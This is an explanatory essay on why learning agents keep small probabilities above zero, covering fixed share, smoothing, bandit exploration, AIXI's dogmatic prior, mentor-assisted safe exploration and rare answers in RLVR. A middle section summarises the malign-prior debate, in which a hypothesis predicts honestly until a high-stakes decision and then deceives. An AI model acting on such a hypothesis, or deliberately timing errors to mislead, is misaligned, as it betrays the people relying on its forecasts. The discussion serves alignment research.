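The best mixing rate is therefore roughly the number of changes divided by the number of rounds. For one change in 1,000 rounds, the rate is about 0.001. Dividing that among ten experts gives each a minimum weight of 0.0001, as in the table.

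An agent seldom knows in advance how often the world will change, but when changes are rare, it is safer to guess too low than too high. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) gives the bound for logarithmic loss, which lets us compare guesses. Suppose there are ten experts and three changes in 1,000 rounds. With α at the best value of 0.003, the agent falls at most 42 bits behind the best sequence of experts. The bound rises to 73 bits with α = 0.000001 and to 174 bits with α = 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds with the same three changes, the bound is still 73 bits for the low guess but exceeds 1,500 bits for the high one.

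In *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, Koolen and de Rooij (2013) list the need to choose a switching rate as one of fixed share's two main drawbacks, since a badly chosen rate adds a loss proportional to the number of rounds. They describe alternatives that lower the rate over time or learn it from the data. Bousquet proposes a method that learns the rate in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*. Its extra loss is at most that of estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, but its memory use grows with the number of experts times the number of rounds.

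The agent can also choose which experts receive the returned weight. Fixed share gives as much to an expert that has never done well as to last year's best. Bousquet and Warmuth instead return weight according to the agent's past distributions, which favours experts that once did well. This helps when the best expert keeps changing but always comes from a small group. If only five of a million experts are ever the best, picking one of the five takes about 2.3 bits, compared with about 20 for picking one of the million. The agent has to identify the five only once. However, the part of the bound that covers the timing of the changes roughly doubles.

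### A prior over switching sequences

A Bayesian could object that the agent's beliefs no longer seem to follow from its prior and its data. The evidence drove expert A's weight down to 10^(−217), and the agent then raised it to 0.001 without any new evidence.

Fixed share is exact Bayesian updating on a different prior. Koolen and de Rooij assign prior probabilities to whole sequences of experts, where each sequence states which expert is best in round 1, round 2 and so on. The prior for fixed share draws the first expert at random. Before each later round, it keeps the same expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws one at random from all n.

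Suppose Bayes' rule, applied to everything observed so far, gives expert j a probability v of having been the best in the round just finished. Expert j will be the best in the next round if it was already the best and no draw took place, which has probability (1 − α)v, or if a draw took place and picked j, which has probability α/n. The sum is the fixed-share formula. The extra step forecasts which expert will be best next, and an agent that believes this prior must make that forecast. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, there are 10^1000 possible sequences of best experts, but the agent needs to store only ten weights because the next best expert depends only on the current one.

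Ordinary Bayesian updating over experts corresponds to a prior that gives probability zero to every sequence containing more than one expert. An agent that rejects the floor as un-Bayesian therefore breaks Cromwell's rule by ruling out a change of expert, which is easy to miss because each expert has a positive prior. Lindley's scientist did much the same with a fair-coin model that ruled out every other bias.

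At the other extreme, an agent that treats all sequences of experts as equally likely never learns anything, as the University of Michigan lecture notes *Fixed Share Forecaster* (2013) show. If every expert is equally likely to be next whatever came before, past success is no reason to trust an expert now, and the weights return to 1/n every round.

The reply justifies a permanent minimum weight only where the truth can change. A detective investigating last year's burglary shouldn't return 1% of the probability to the cleared suspects every morning, since the culprit can't have changed overnight. The detective instead needs a positive prior on each suspect and some allowance for mistaken evidence, such as a false alibi. The regret bound, however, holds whether or not the agent believes the prior, so someone who isn't a Bayesian can use fixed share as insurance.

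### When small weights add up

It is cheap to protect ten experts. Protecting every word in a language is not. Suppose a program estimates word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words, using a vocabulary of 50,000. If it sets each word's probability to its share of the sample, every word missing from the sample gets zero, and any sentence containing such a word counts as impossible. Additive smoothing avoids this by adding a small number, called a pseudocount, to every word's count:

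probability = (count + a) / (N + aV)

Here a is the pseudocount, N is the sample size and V is the vocabulary size. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the version with a = 1, known as add-one smoothing, to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

With add-one smoothing, each unseen word gets a probability of 1/51,000, or about 0.002%, which looks harmless. But a sample of 1,000 words contains at most 1,000 different ones, so at least 49,000 words are unseen. Together they receive at least 49,000/51,000, or 96%, of the probability. If "the" appeared 60 times in the sample, its estimated probability falls from 6% to 0.12%. Smaller pseudocounts do less damage:

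| Pseudocount | Minimum total probability of unseen words | Probability of "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 4.0% |
| 0.001 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 6.0% |

A pseudocount is a positive prior rather than a permanent minimum, so more data dilute it. After ten million words, even add-one smoothing leaves at most 0.5% of the probability for unseen words. The problem arises when there are many more options than observations.

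Good–Turing estimation, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the total probability of unseen words from the sample. The estimate is the number of words that appeared exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. The reasoning is that a word removed at random from a sample of 1,000 would be new to someone who had seen the other 999 only if it appeared exactly once. If 300 of the 1,000 words appeared once, the estimate is 30%. For such a sample, a pseudocount of 0.01 is about right, and add-one smoothing reserves far too much probability for unseen words.

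The reserved probability has to come from the words that did appear. Good–Turing replaces a count of r with

(r + 1) × (number of words seen r + 1 times) / (number of words seen r times)

If 300 words appeared once and 60 appeared twice, a word that appeared once gets an adjusted count of 2 × 60/300, or 0.4. If every word in the sample appeared at least twice, the method reserves no probability for unseen words, so a cautious programmer would still add a small minimum probability. The programmer also has to divide the reserve among the unseen words. If word frequencies from other texts are available, dividing the reserve in proportion to them wastes less of it than dividing it equally.

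### How one zero can veto an outcome

Whether an expert's small weight affects the final forecast depends on how the agent combines the forecasts. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) compares two methods. Linear pooling is an ordinary weighted average. Logarithmic pooling is a weighted geometric average, in which the agent raises each expert's probability for an outcome to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

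Suppose three forecasters have equal weights. Two of them put the chance of a flood at 20%, and the table shows how the pooled forecast depends on the third.

| Third forecaster's probability | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| One in a million | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Zero | 13.3% | 0% |

Under geometric averaging, a forecaster with a weight of only 1% can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A forecast of one in a million comes close to a veto. If every outcome gets a zero from at least one forecaster, all the products are zero and there is no pooled forecast. Under arithmetic averaging, a forecaster with a weight of 1% who gives a flood a 20% chance guarantees it a pooled probability of at least 0.2%, whatever the others think. The floors in fixed share rely on this guarantee, because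 the agent averages its experts' forecasts arithmetically.

Arithmetic averaging is not always better, since it also guarantees an unreliable forecaster with a 1% weight some influence on the forecast. Lee and colleagues prefer geometric averaging for another reason. They measure how well a pooled forecast suits a member by the expected logarithm of the probabilities that the member gave to the outcomes. On this measure, a geometric average can make every member better off if there are at least three possible outcomes, whereas an arithmetic average can never make some members better off without making others worse off. They assume that every forecast gives every outcome a positive probability, so no member can veto an outcome. An agent using their method therefore has to set a minimum probability for every outcome in each forecast before combining them.

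### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

A hypothesis can give every observation so far the same probability as a better hypothesis does and then make a disastrous forecast, just as a borrower can repay ten small loans in order to default on a large one. Until their predictions differ, Bayes' rule multiplies both hypotheses' weights by the same factors, so the ratio between them stays what it was at the start. If the worse hypothesis began with a thousandth of the other's weight, it still has a thousandth after a billion observations.

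Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this is a serious problem for the universal prior. That prior gives every program that predicts the data a weight that halves with each extra bit of program length. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the fullest statement of the argument. The argument has drawn many replies, including *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* by the blogger nostalgebraist.

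Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, takes only a few bytes to specify. Xu guesses that specifying a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, together with a rule for reading data out of it, might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. These beings might work out that their physics is simple, and that anyone elsewhere who uses the universal prior therefore gives weight to programs that simulate them. They could then arrange for the data read out of their universe to match what an important decision-maker observes. Once the decision-maker relied on their program's predictions, they could insert a false one when it would change a decision in their favour.

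This matters only if programs that contain such beings have substantial weight compared with honest ones. An honest program has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one camera or sensor in the whole universe, which may take many bits. The beings can save some of those bits by concentrating on the agents worth influencing. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and about one decision in a thousand, which together would give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits over a program that spreads its predictions evenly. These figures are speculative, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

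One objection is that a program which predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one that is always honest. Xu answers that the program needs no extra code for the switch, because the decision to cheat comes from the beings' own reasoning. Another objection is that different groups would want different things, so their influence would cancel out. Xu thinks one simple universe might dominate, or the groups might take turns.

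A critic makes a more technical objection in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The beings can't observe which feature of their universe the program reads out, so however intelligent they are, their guesses can't beat the odds that their uncertainty allows. Christiano replies that they don't need to find the right feature, because they can ignore the features that nobody could control and write their message into many of the others at once. He adds that a camera on Earth, not designed for the purpose, is also an unlikely thing for a program to read out. The two did not reach agreement.

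Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved partway towards Christiano's view. An agent using the universal prior doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it is predicting, so it finds its own situation more surprising than it should and may accept strange explanations for it. Even so, Wyeth lists many conditions the beings' universe would have to meet. It must be simple, produce life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

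No computer can run the universal prior exactly, but Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the dispute is still relevant because the argument doesn't depend on that prior. A reviewer commenting below Xu's essay similarly says that the problem could affect any sufficiently powerful reasoner that favours simple explanations and forms hypotheses directly about its own observations. Xu considers penalising programs that run for a long time, which would count against simulated universes but might not exclude them.

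Defenders of the universal prior often cite its bound on total error, which is 50 bits if the right program is 50 bits long. Over a million predictions, this limits the average error to 0.00005 bits per prediction. But the bound still allows a few large errors, and it doesn't limit when they happen. If the right program assigns near certainty to an outcome and the agent gives it one chance in a thousand, that adds only about ten bits of error, so the agent could make five such mistakes. One commenter on Wyeth's post defends a computable version of the universal prior with a bound of this kind. Another replies that a hypothesis with goals of its own can stay well within the bound and choose when to make its deliberate errors.

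The bound measures errors in bits, and a wrong forecast of drizzle can add as many bits of error as a wrong forecast that a dam will hold. If the dam's failure destroys the agent, the agent cannot benefit from its accuracy on the other predictions. The fixed-share bound has the same limitation, because it assumes that the loss in any round is at most one unit.

A standing floor gives only partial protection. If the agent keeps at least 1% on an honest hypothesis on which the dam will almost certainly fail, it gives the failure a probability of nearly 1% or more, which may be enough for it to order an evacuation. But the agent can't tell from past accuracy which hypotheses are honest, so it has to give the dishonest ones the same minimum. A commenter on Xu's essay suggests that an AI system should stop and ask a human supervisor when its motives conflict. The reply is that a system that stops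 at every small conflict will stop constantly, while one that tolerates small conflicts may still follow a malign hypothesis if that hypothesis holds nearly all the weight.

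## Exploration: giving every action some probability

An agent using fixed share sees how every expert did in each round, including the experts it gave almost no weight. An agent that acts in the world usually sees only the results of its own actions, like the diner who never tries the restaurant next door. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they play. Under bandit feedback, a positive prior on "the other restaurant is better" can stay unchanged forever, because the diner gets no evidence about that restaurant.

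The agent therefore needs to avoid zero probabilities in its policy as well as in its beliefs. The usual way to do this is exploration, which means taking actions that look inferior in order to learn about them.

### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that an agent can give every hypothesis a positive probability and still never try anything new. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts from a universal prior over environments, where an environment is a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after each action. It updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of the rewards it will bring.

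Take any computable policy π, however bad. Leike and Hutter build a prior that makes AIXI follow it:

1. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, the weighted average of all computable environments.
2. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and pays a reward of zero forever after the first deviation.
3. Choose a small number ε and mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

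The new mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight. Its two parts add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio matters here. While the agent follows π, both parts give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between them. The probability of ν stays at

(1/2) / (1/2 + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

Deviating from π has value 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore never deviates as long as the expected value of following π is greater than ε.

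With ε = 0.1, the probability of ν is 1/1.1, or about 91%, and it stays there even after a billion steps. Suppose AIXI expects π to earn 0.2 per step, while another policy would in fact earn 1. AIXI assigns only a 9% probability to deviating being safe, so it values deviating at no more than about 0.09 and keeps following π. A single deviation that brought any reward would prove ν false, but AIXI never deviates because it expects to earn less by doing so.

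The correct view has a weight of 9% in this example, which is not small. If evidence were coming in, three or four bits would raise it to even odds.

Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the expected punishment keeps the agent following an arbitrary ideology. An unlucky choice of programming language for the universal prior could produce such a prior. A bad choice of language adds a limited number of errors when an agent only predicts, but there is no such limit when it acts. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well, or as badly, as that policy in every environment.

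### When experiments stop paying

Bayesian agents stop experimenting under reasonable priors as well as under contrived ones like the dogmatic prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes Laurent Orseau's proof that this happens to every agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. Orseau calls it the good enough effect. At some point the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough, and if the world changes afterwards, the agent may never find out.

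Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a simple example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the risky action gives 1 from the start and a 50% chance that it always gives 0. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Trying the risky action once and then keeping the better action is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

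Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent returns to the safe action permanently. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will never receive them.

The agent has correctly calculated from its own probabilities that it should stop. The argument for making it explore anyway is that its prior may be wrong.

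### Epsilon-greedy exploration

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the best-looking action but sometimes picks one at random. With n actions and an exploration rate of ε (unrelated to the ε in the dogmatic prior), the probabilities are

best-looking action: 1 − ε + ε/n

every other action: ε/n

This rule gives every action a fixed minimum probability. An agent with ten actions and ε = 0.01 would deviate from a dogmatic policy after about 110 steps on average. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds the rule to Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts the value of its own actions. The added exploration allows a proof that the agent eventually performs close to the best possible, without the unjustified assumptions of an earlier proof. Small action probabilities are also useful in training language models, which learn only from answers they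 sometimes give, and in decision theory, where some theorists use them to define what an untaken action would have led to.

If ε stays constant, the agent keeps losing reward to exploration at the same rate, however much it has learned. Suppose the best of ten actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes an inferior action on 9% of steps and loses 45 units of reward per thousand steps. A decaying schedule lowers ε over time, so the loss shrinks. The table shows the average number of random choices under four schedules.

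| Exploration rate at step t | Random choices in 1,000 steps | Random choices in a million steps | Does exploration end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | No |
| 1/√t | 62 | 2,000 | No |
| 1/t | 7.5 | 14.4 | No |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes |

Under 1/√t and 1/t, the share of random steps falls towards zero, and so does the average reward lost to them per step. The number of random steps still grows without limit, so the agent keeps returning to every action. Under 1/t, however, that number grows very slowly. In a million steps, each of ten actions gets about 1.4 random trials on average, too few to learn much from noisy rewards.

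Decaying schedules work less well when the world changes. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can miss events that become exponentially rare. Suppose something is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of times the agent explores at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to one, and the agent has a 29% chance of never exploring at any of them. A schedule that decays more slowly would catch this pattern but could miss a rarer one.

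### Learning from actions the agent rarely takes

An agent that seldom tries an action also has trouble interpreting the results. Exp3, an algorithm by Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, applies the exponential-weights update to bandit problems in which an opponent may have chosen the losses. The update needs a loss for every action, but the agent sees only one. As Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, explains, Exp3 fills the gaps by importance weighting. If the agent takes an action that had probability p, then

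estimated loss = actual loss / p

and the estimate for every other action is 0. Suppose p is 0.01 and the true loss is 1. The estimate is 100 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, so it averages 1, as it should. This works for any p above zero. If p is zero, the estimate is always 0 and the agent learns nothing.

The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far off. When the true loss is 1, their variance (the average squared distance from the truth) is 1/p − 1, which is 1 for p = 0.5, 99 for p = 0.01 and 999,999 for p = one in a million. One bad result from a rare action can lower its weight so much that the agent hardly ever tries it again. Exp3 does well on average, but the estimates vary too much to guarantee that any particular run will go well.

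Auer and colleagues therefore created a variant called Exp3.P, which mixes a uniform distribution into the agent's choices. With K actions and a mixing rate of γ,

p = (1 − γ) × (the action's share of the total weight) + γ/K

If K is 10 and γ is 0.1, every action has a probability of at least 0.01, so dividing a loss by that probability multiplies it by at most 100. But the agent has to keep taking actions it knows are bad. Proofs of this type typically require at least about √(KT) random trials over T rounds, or roughly 3,200 for ten actions and a million rounds. Neu reports that algorithms with this kind of minimum probability tend to do poorly even on very simple problems.

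Many researchers thought such a floor was unavoidable for guarantees about individual runs, but Neu proved that it isn't. Neu's method, implicit exploration, changes the estimate and leaves the policy alone:

estimated loss = actual loss / (p + γ)

With γ = 0.01, no estimate exceeds 100, however small p becomes. The drawback is that the estimates are biased downward. An action with p = 0.001 and a true loss of 1 has an average estimated loss of 0.09. Rarely tried actions therefore look better than they are, which leads the agent to try them again. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes the method as "merely pretending to explore". For ten actions and a million rounds, Neu's bound shows that the regret is below 24,500 with 95% probability, or about 0.024 per round.

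Neu also compared the algorithms in a simulation with ten actions and a million rounds, in which one action went from worst to best halfway through. Over a wide range of settings, implicit exploration did much better than Exp3.P, and it was less sensitive to the learning rate than plain Exp3.

Implicit exploration replaces the floor that steadies the estimates, but something like a floor remains. In several of Neu's experiments, the agent still tried every action about √T times, though nothing forced it to. For tracking a changing world, where the benchmark is the best sequence of actions with a limited number of changes, Neu brings back the mixing step from fixed share, which gives every action a minimum probability.

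### Thompson sampling

Epsilon-greedy exploration spreads its random trials equally over all actions, including those the agent has good reason to think are bad. Thompson sampling instead tries each action as often as the agent believes it to be the best one. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts as if that hypothesis were true, updates on the result and draws again. A diner who sees a 2% chance that the restaurant next door is better goes there on about 2% of evenings. If that chance falls to one in a million, the diner goes there on about one evening in a million.

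In more complicated environments, the agent has to act on each hypothesis for a while, because some courses of action produce reward only after many steps. Leike proved that if the true environment is on the agent's countable list, a version of Thompson sampling that does this is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best value still achievable shrinks to zero. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps acting on it from time to time. If a false hypothesis predicts more reward than the true environment gives, the agent discovers this when it acts on that hypothesis.

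Thompson sampling also escapes the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, about one draw in eleven gives an environment other than ν, and the agent then follows the best policy for that environment. If that policy differs from π, the agent deviates from π and can find out that ν is false.

The method needs only a positive prior and sets no fixed minimum probability for each action. However, the agent never draws a hypothesis with a prior of zero, so it can give zero probability to actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

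### When one action is fatal

The calculations so far assume that the agent can recover from any bad action. Suppose instead that one of the ten actions is fatal. If an epsilon-greedy agent keeps ε at 0.01, it takes the fatal action with probability 0.001 at each step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000. Decaying schedules help less than one might hope:

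| Exploration rate at step t | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives a million steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 1/√t | 0.2% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 1/t | 47% | 24% | 0% |
| 1/t² | 84% | 84% | 84% |

When some actions are fatal, only an agent that stops exploring has any chance of surviving forever. Fatal actions could be excluded from the probability floor, but only if the agent knows which ones they are. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty as the Heaven or Hell problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No method of exploring can guarantee a good result, because the first action determines all later reward.

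Averages can hide this kind of risk. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of a delivery robot with two routes. One is crowded. It takes only 10 steps, but on average a passer-by wrecks the robot once in every hundred trips. The other takes 20 steps and is safe. Over 1,000 steps, the robot averages about 63 deliveries on the crowded route and makes 50 on the safe one. A designer who looks only at the average over many runs would choose the crowded route and lose the robot in 63% of them. Over 10,000 steps, the robot makes 500 deliveries on the safe route and averages 99 on the crowded one.

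### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues proved that the danger extends beyond random exploration to every agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every computable environment, the value of such an agent's policy approaches, with probability 1, the best value achievable from wherever the agent has ended up. This standard is lenient in one respect, because an agent in a trap meets it if nothing it could do there would help.

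The theorem assumes No Heaven, meaning that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, the value of receiving maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent doesn't keep getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

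The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps having the opportunity to try some course of action but stops after 50 tries.
2. Imagine an environment identical to the real one, except that the 51st try brings maximal rewards forever. It is computable, and it fits everything the agent has seen.
3. In that environment, the best achievable value is 1 whenever the opportunity comes up. By No Heaven, the agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there.
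4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try the course of action infinitely often.
5. If each try has at least a 1% chance of causing an event, the chance of avoiding the event over N tries is at most 0.99^N, which shrinks to zero.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent must eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call losing this ability incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose performance approaches the optimum only on average over time, a group in which they include Thompson sampling.

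The theorem sets no date for the disaster, which may come long after anyone has stopped using the agent. I think the theorem is mainly an argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal. The hypothesis that the 51st try leads to paradise might deserve a probability of one in 10^100, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to test it anyway. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried, even though that meant he could never settle the question. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

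### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor such as a human expert. The rest of the time, Mentee maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, as AIXI does. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot, which it measures by how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy would move. For a stretch of m steps with an expected information gain of I, it calculates

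min(1, η × I/m)

where η sets how readily it explores. Its probability of deferring at any step is a weighted average of this quantity over stretches of different lengths and recent starting points. Mentee begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only so much for it to learn, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor.

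Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid containing reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and than three agents that explore for themselves, including one that used Thompson sampling. Those three explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

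Mentee's guarantee doesn't cover the steps it takes on its own, when it could still run into a danger it has misjudged. Its exploration also misses any action to which the mentor's policy gives zero probability. If the mentor never opens a certain door, deferring will never reveal what is behind it. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy showing that, with a finite number of states, an agent can approach the best possible performance even if its mentor is mediocre, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has a nonzero probability of taking the best one.

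Plaut and colleagues allow an infinite number of states. They assume that similar situations call for similar actions, and their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an early fall into a trap counts against the agent. Both the average shortfall per step and the rate of requests for help approach zero.

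However, progress may be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Cutting the bound on the average shortfall per step to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps for n = 1 and 10^22 times as many for n = 10.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) combines random exploration with a safety trigger. At random and increasingly rare intervals, the agent follows one of several trusted mentors for a while. It also hands control to a mentor whenever the reward it expects falls too low. At that point, an agent under a dogmatic prior may instead break away from its policy, because it has little reward left to lose.

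### Fallbacks and undoing mistakes

Some AI systems may not have a mentor available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either act or abstain. Abstaining earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Acting earns at most 1 but may do unlimited harm. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in familiar situations and that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. For example, if acting earns 0.5 in a familiar case and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance from that case, the worst possible reward is −1.5 at a distance of 2 and −999.5 at a distance of 1,000.

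Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always acts in the first round, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can have infinite expected regret. Their cautious algorithm explores only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and its average regret per round approaches zero if all situations come from the same distribution. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero.

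Another approach is to give the agent a safe but conservative policy to fall back on, as the SOOPER algorithm does in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026). Before each action, the agent adds the harm it has already done to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the fallback. If the total is below a fixed limit, it takes the action. With a limit of 10 and harm of 4 so far, it can take an action with an estimate of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7. It tries riskier behaviour only in a simulation that it builds from its own data.

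Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its budget with high probability throughout learning, provided that the fallback is safe and the agent's uncertainty estimates are accurate. They also test the agent on standard benchmarks and physical hardware.

A poor fallback can be worse than none. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a permanent recovery policy cut falls during training by factors of about 21, 2 and 3 on three simulated robots, compared with a standard learning algorithm. But on a fourth robot, recovery policies below a certain quality roughly tripled the number of falls.

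Designers can also make more mistakes reversible. *Planarian* (2026) addresses language-model agents that delete files, install the wrong software or write bad entries to a database. It proposes managing the state of the agent's environment so that the agent can try alternatives separately and undo those that go wrong. In such an environment, the main downside of a random action is the time it takes. The method can't undo effects outside the saved state, such as those of an email that someone has already read.

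## Rare answers in the training of language models

In one common kind of training, a language model learns only from answers it writes itself, and it never tries most of the answers it could write. Every possible answer keeps a probability above zero, but training can make a correct answer so unlikely that the model will practically never write it.

### How the training works

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

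probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary)

Since e raised to any finite power is positive, no token gets a probability of exactly zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive but can be tiny. If an answer needs ten tokens that each have a probability of 1%, its probability is at most one in 10^20.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers automatically, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution to a maths problem. A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

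1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

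If one of eight answers is correct, it has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Epsilon-greedy exploration would be a poor remedy, because even a 1% chance of a random token at each step would put about ten random tokens into a 1,000-token answer.

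### Positive but never sampled

Suppose the correct answers to a problem have a total probability of s. All n independent samples miss them with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^n

| Probability of a correct answer | Chance of one in 8 samples | In 256 samples | In 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% | 56% |
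| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| One in a billion | 0.0000008% | 0.00003% | 0.0008% |

An answer is a practical zero when its probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples anyone will take. Practical zeros are much harder to overcome than small priors. Twenty observations that each provide one bit of evidence for a hypothesis can raise it from a prior of one in a million to about even odds, but a model needs about a million samples, on average, to produce an answer of that probability once.

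An answer that never appears in a set of samples may still have a nonzero probability. If 8,192 samples contain no correct answer, the probability of a correct answer is unlikely to be above 0.04%, but it could be anything below that. Some sampling methods can also reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only enough of the most likely tokens at each step to cover a set share of the probability, such as 95%, and drops the rest. An answer that needs a dropped token can't appear.

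### Questions gained and lost

Researchers measure how many problems a model can solve with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reliably raises pass@1. To see what happens to rarer successes, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested models before and after RLVR on the same questions, with the same number of samples for each model. They took 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question for most maths comparisons and 1,024 to 16,384 for other tasks. They then sorted the questions by which of the two models, if either, ever produced a correct answer.

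One of the trained models was ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with RLVR for an unusually long time. Out of 3,404 questions, both it and the original model solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The trained model lost 175 questions that the original could solve and gained 48 that the original couldn't. All eight models in the main comparison lost more questions than they gained, though the margin was sometimes small. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Nemotron series lost 23 and gained 8.

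Pass@1, the accuracy with one attempt per question, can hide these losses. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model got 28% of questions right in one attempt and the original model got 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the original reached 40% and the ProRL model only 30%. On a graph-colouring task, RLVR raised one-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training had made correct answers much more likely on this task, but the original model could already produce them.

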